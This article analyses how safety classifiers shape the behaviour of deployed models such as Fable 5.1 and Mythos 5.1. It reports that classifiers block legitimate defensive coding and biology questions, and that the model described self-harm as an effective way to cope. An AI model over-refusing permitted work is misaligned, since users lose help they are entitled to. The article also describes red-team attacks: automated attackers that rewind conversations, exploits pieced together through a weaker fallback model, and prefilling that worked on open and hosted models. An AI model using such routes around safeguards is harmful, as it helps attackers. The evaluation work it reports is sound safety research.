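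Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show how much classifiers can affect what a deployed system does. The two have identical weights, but Fable is public, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 trials. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers fire consistently, and on most interfaces a weaker model, Opus 4.8, then answers. Anthropic therefore treats Fable's performance on these tasks as nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8.

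Fable 5.1's classifiers also reached the ceiling of a test that measures how many examples they flag from a fixed set of known harmful cybersecurity work. For a harder test, Anthropic had a model without safety training attack the system. The attacking model could make up to 400 calls per task and return to an earlier point in the conversation. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test.

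### False alarms and other costs

Classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cybersecurity, so it expects to keep blocking some harmless requests.

The number of false positives a classifier produces depends on what its provider intends it to block. When Fable 5 came out, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic named biology as one of three categories in which it measured few false positives. The classifier may have improved in the meantime. But Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to block that use, so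 blocking a harmless question that its policy covers does not count.

This definition affects what customers pay. Since that September, Anthropic has charged for requests in those three categories that a classifier refuses before the model produces any output. It still does not charge for such refusals in other categories, including cybersecurity, which suggests it is less confident in its classifiers for them. Users also get worse answers when a weaker model handles a question that the stronger one could have answered safely.

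### Which layer refused?

Outside testers usually attack the complete system. Trajectory Labs, a company testing Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for published flaws. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one with critical parts from a second, less capable model. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

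A third company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 with both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker got useful information for two questions, both from the second group.

These results are good evidence that the deployed system resists attacks in cybersecurity. They are much weaker evidence about the model's own refusals, because either the model or a classifier may have stopped any given request. Repeating the same attacks with the classifiers off would show which requests the model refuses on its own. Without that comparison, a developer could weaken a model's safety training and still see the same test results, as long as the classifiers blocked the requests the model no longer refused.

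Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallback models behaved slightly worse in the audit than Mythos 5.1 alone. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model took over and sometimes answered when Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic adds that these extra answers do not necessarily mean more harm, because the older models may be less able to give dangerous help.

### Models that anyone can download

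A person who downloads a model controls everything that the newest APIs restrict, and no classifier runs unless they install one, so the remaining refusals must come from the model's weights.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss resisted harmful demonstrations but not prefilling. Prefilling also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model, but Anthropic could change its API to stop most outside users from prefilling its later models. OpenAI can't do this for copies of gpt-oss that run on other people's computers.

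Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can add a safety prompt or classifiers and decide which settings to accept. OpenRouter, for example, passes an option called "safe_prompt" to Mistral, a French developer of open and commercial models. A model with the same weights may therefore refuse harmful requests more reliably on one service than on another, so a test of one host is weak evidence about the rest.

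Developers can also fix a problem more easily in a hosted model than in a downloaded one. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes described self-harm as an effective way to cope with difficult emotions. It added instructions to the claude.ai system prompt, which partly solved the problem for everyone on the website, and encouraged developers on the API to add similar protections. The developer of an open model can publish the same advice or release new weights, but people can keep using the old copy with any prompt they like.
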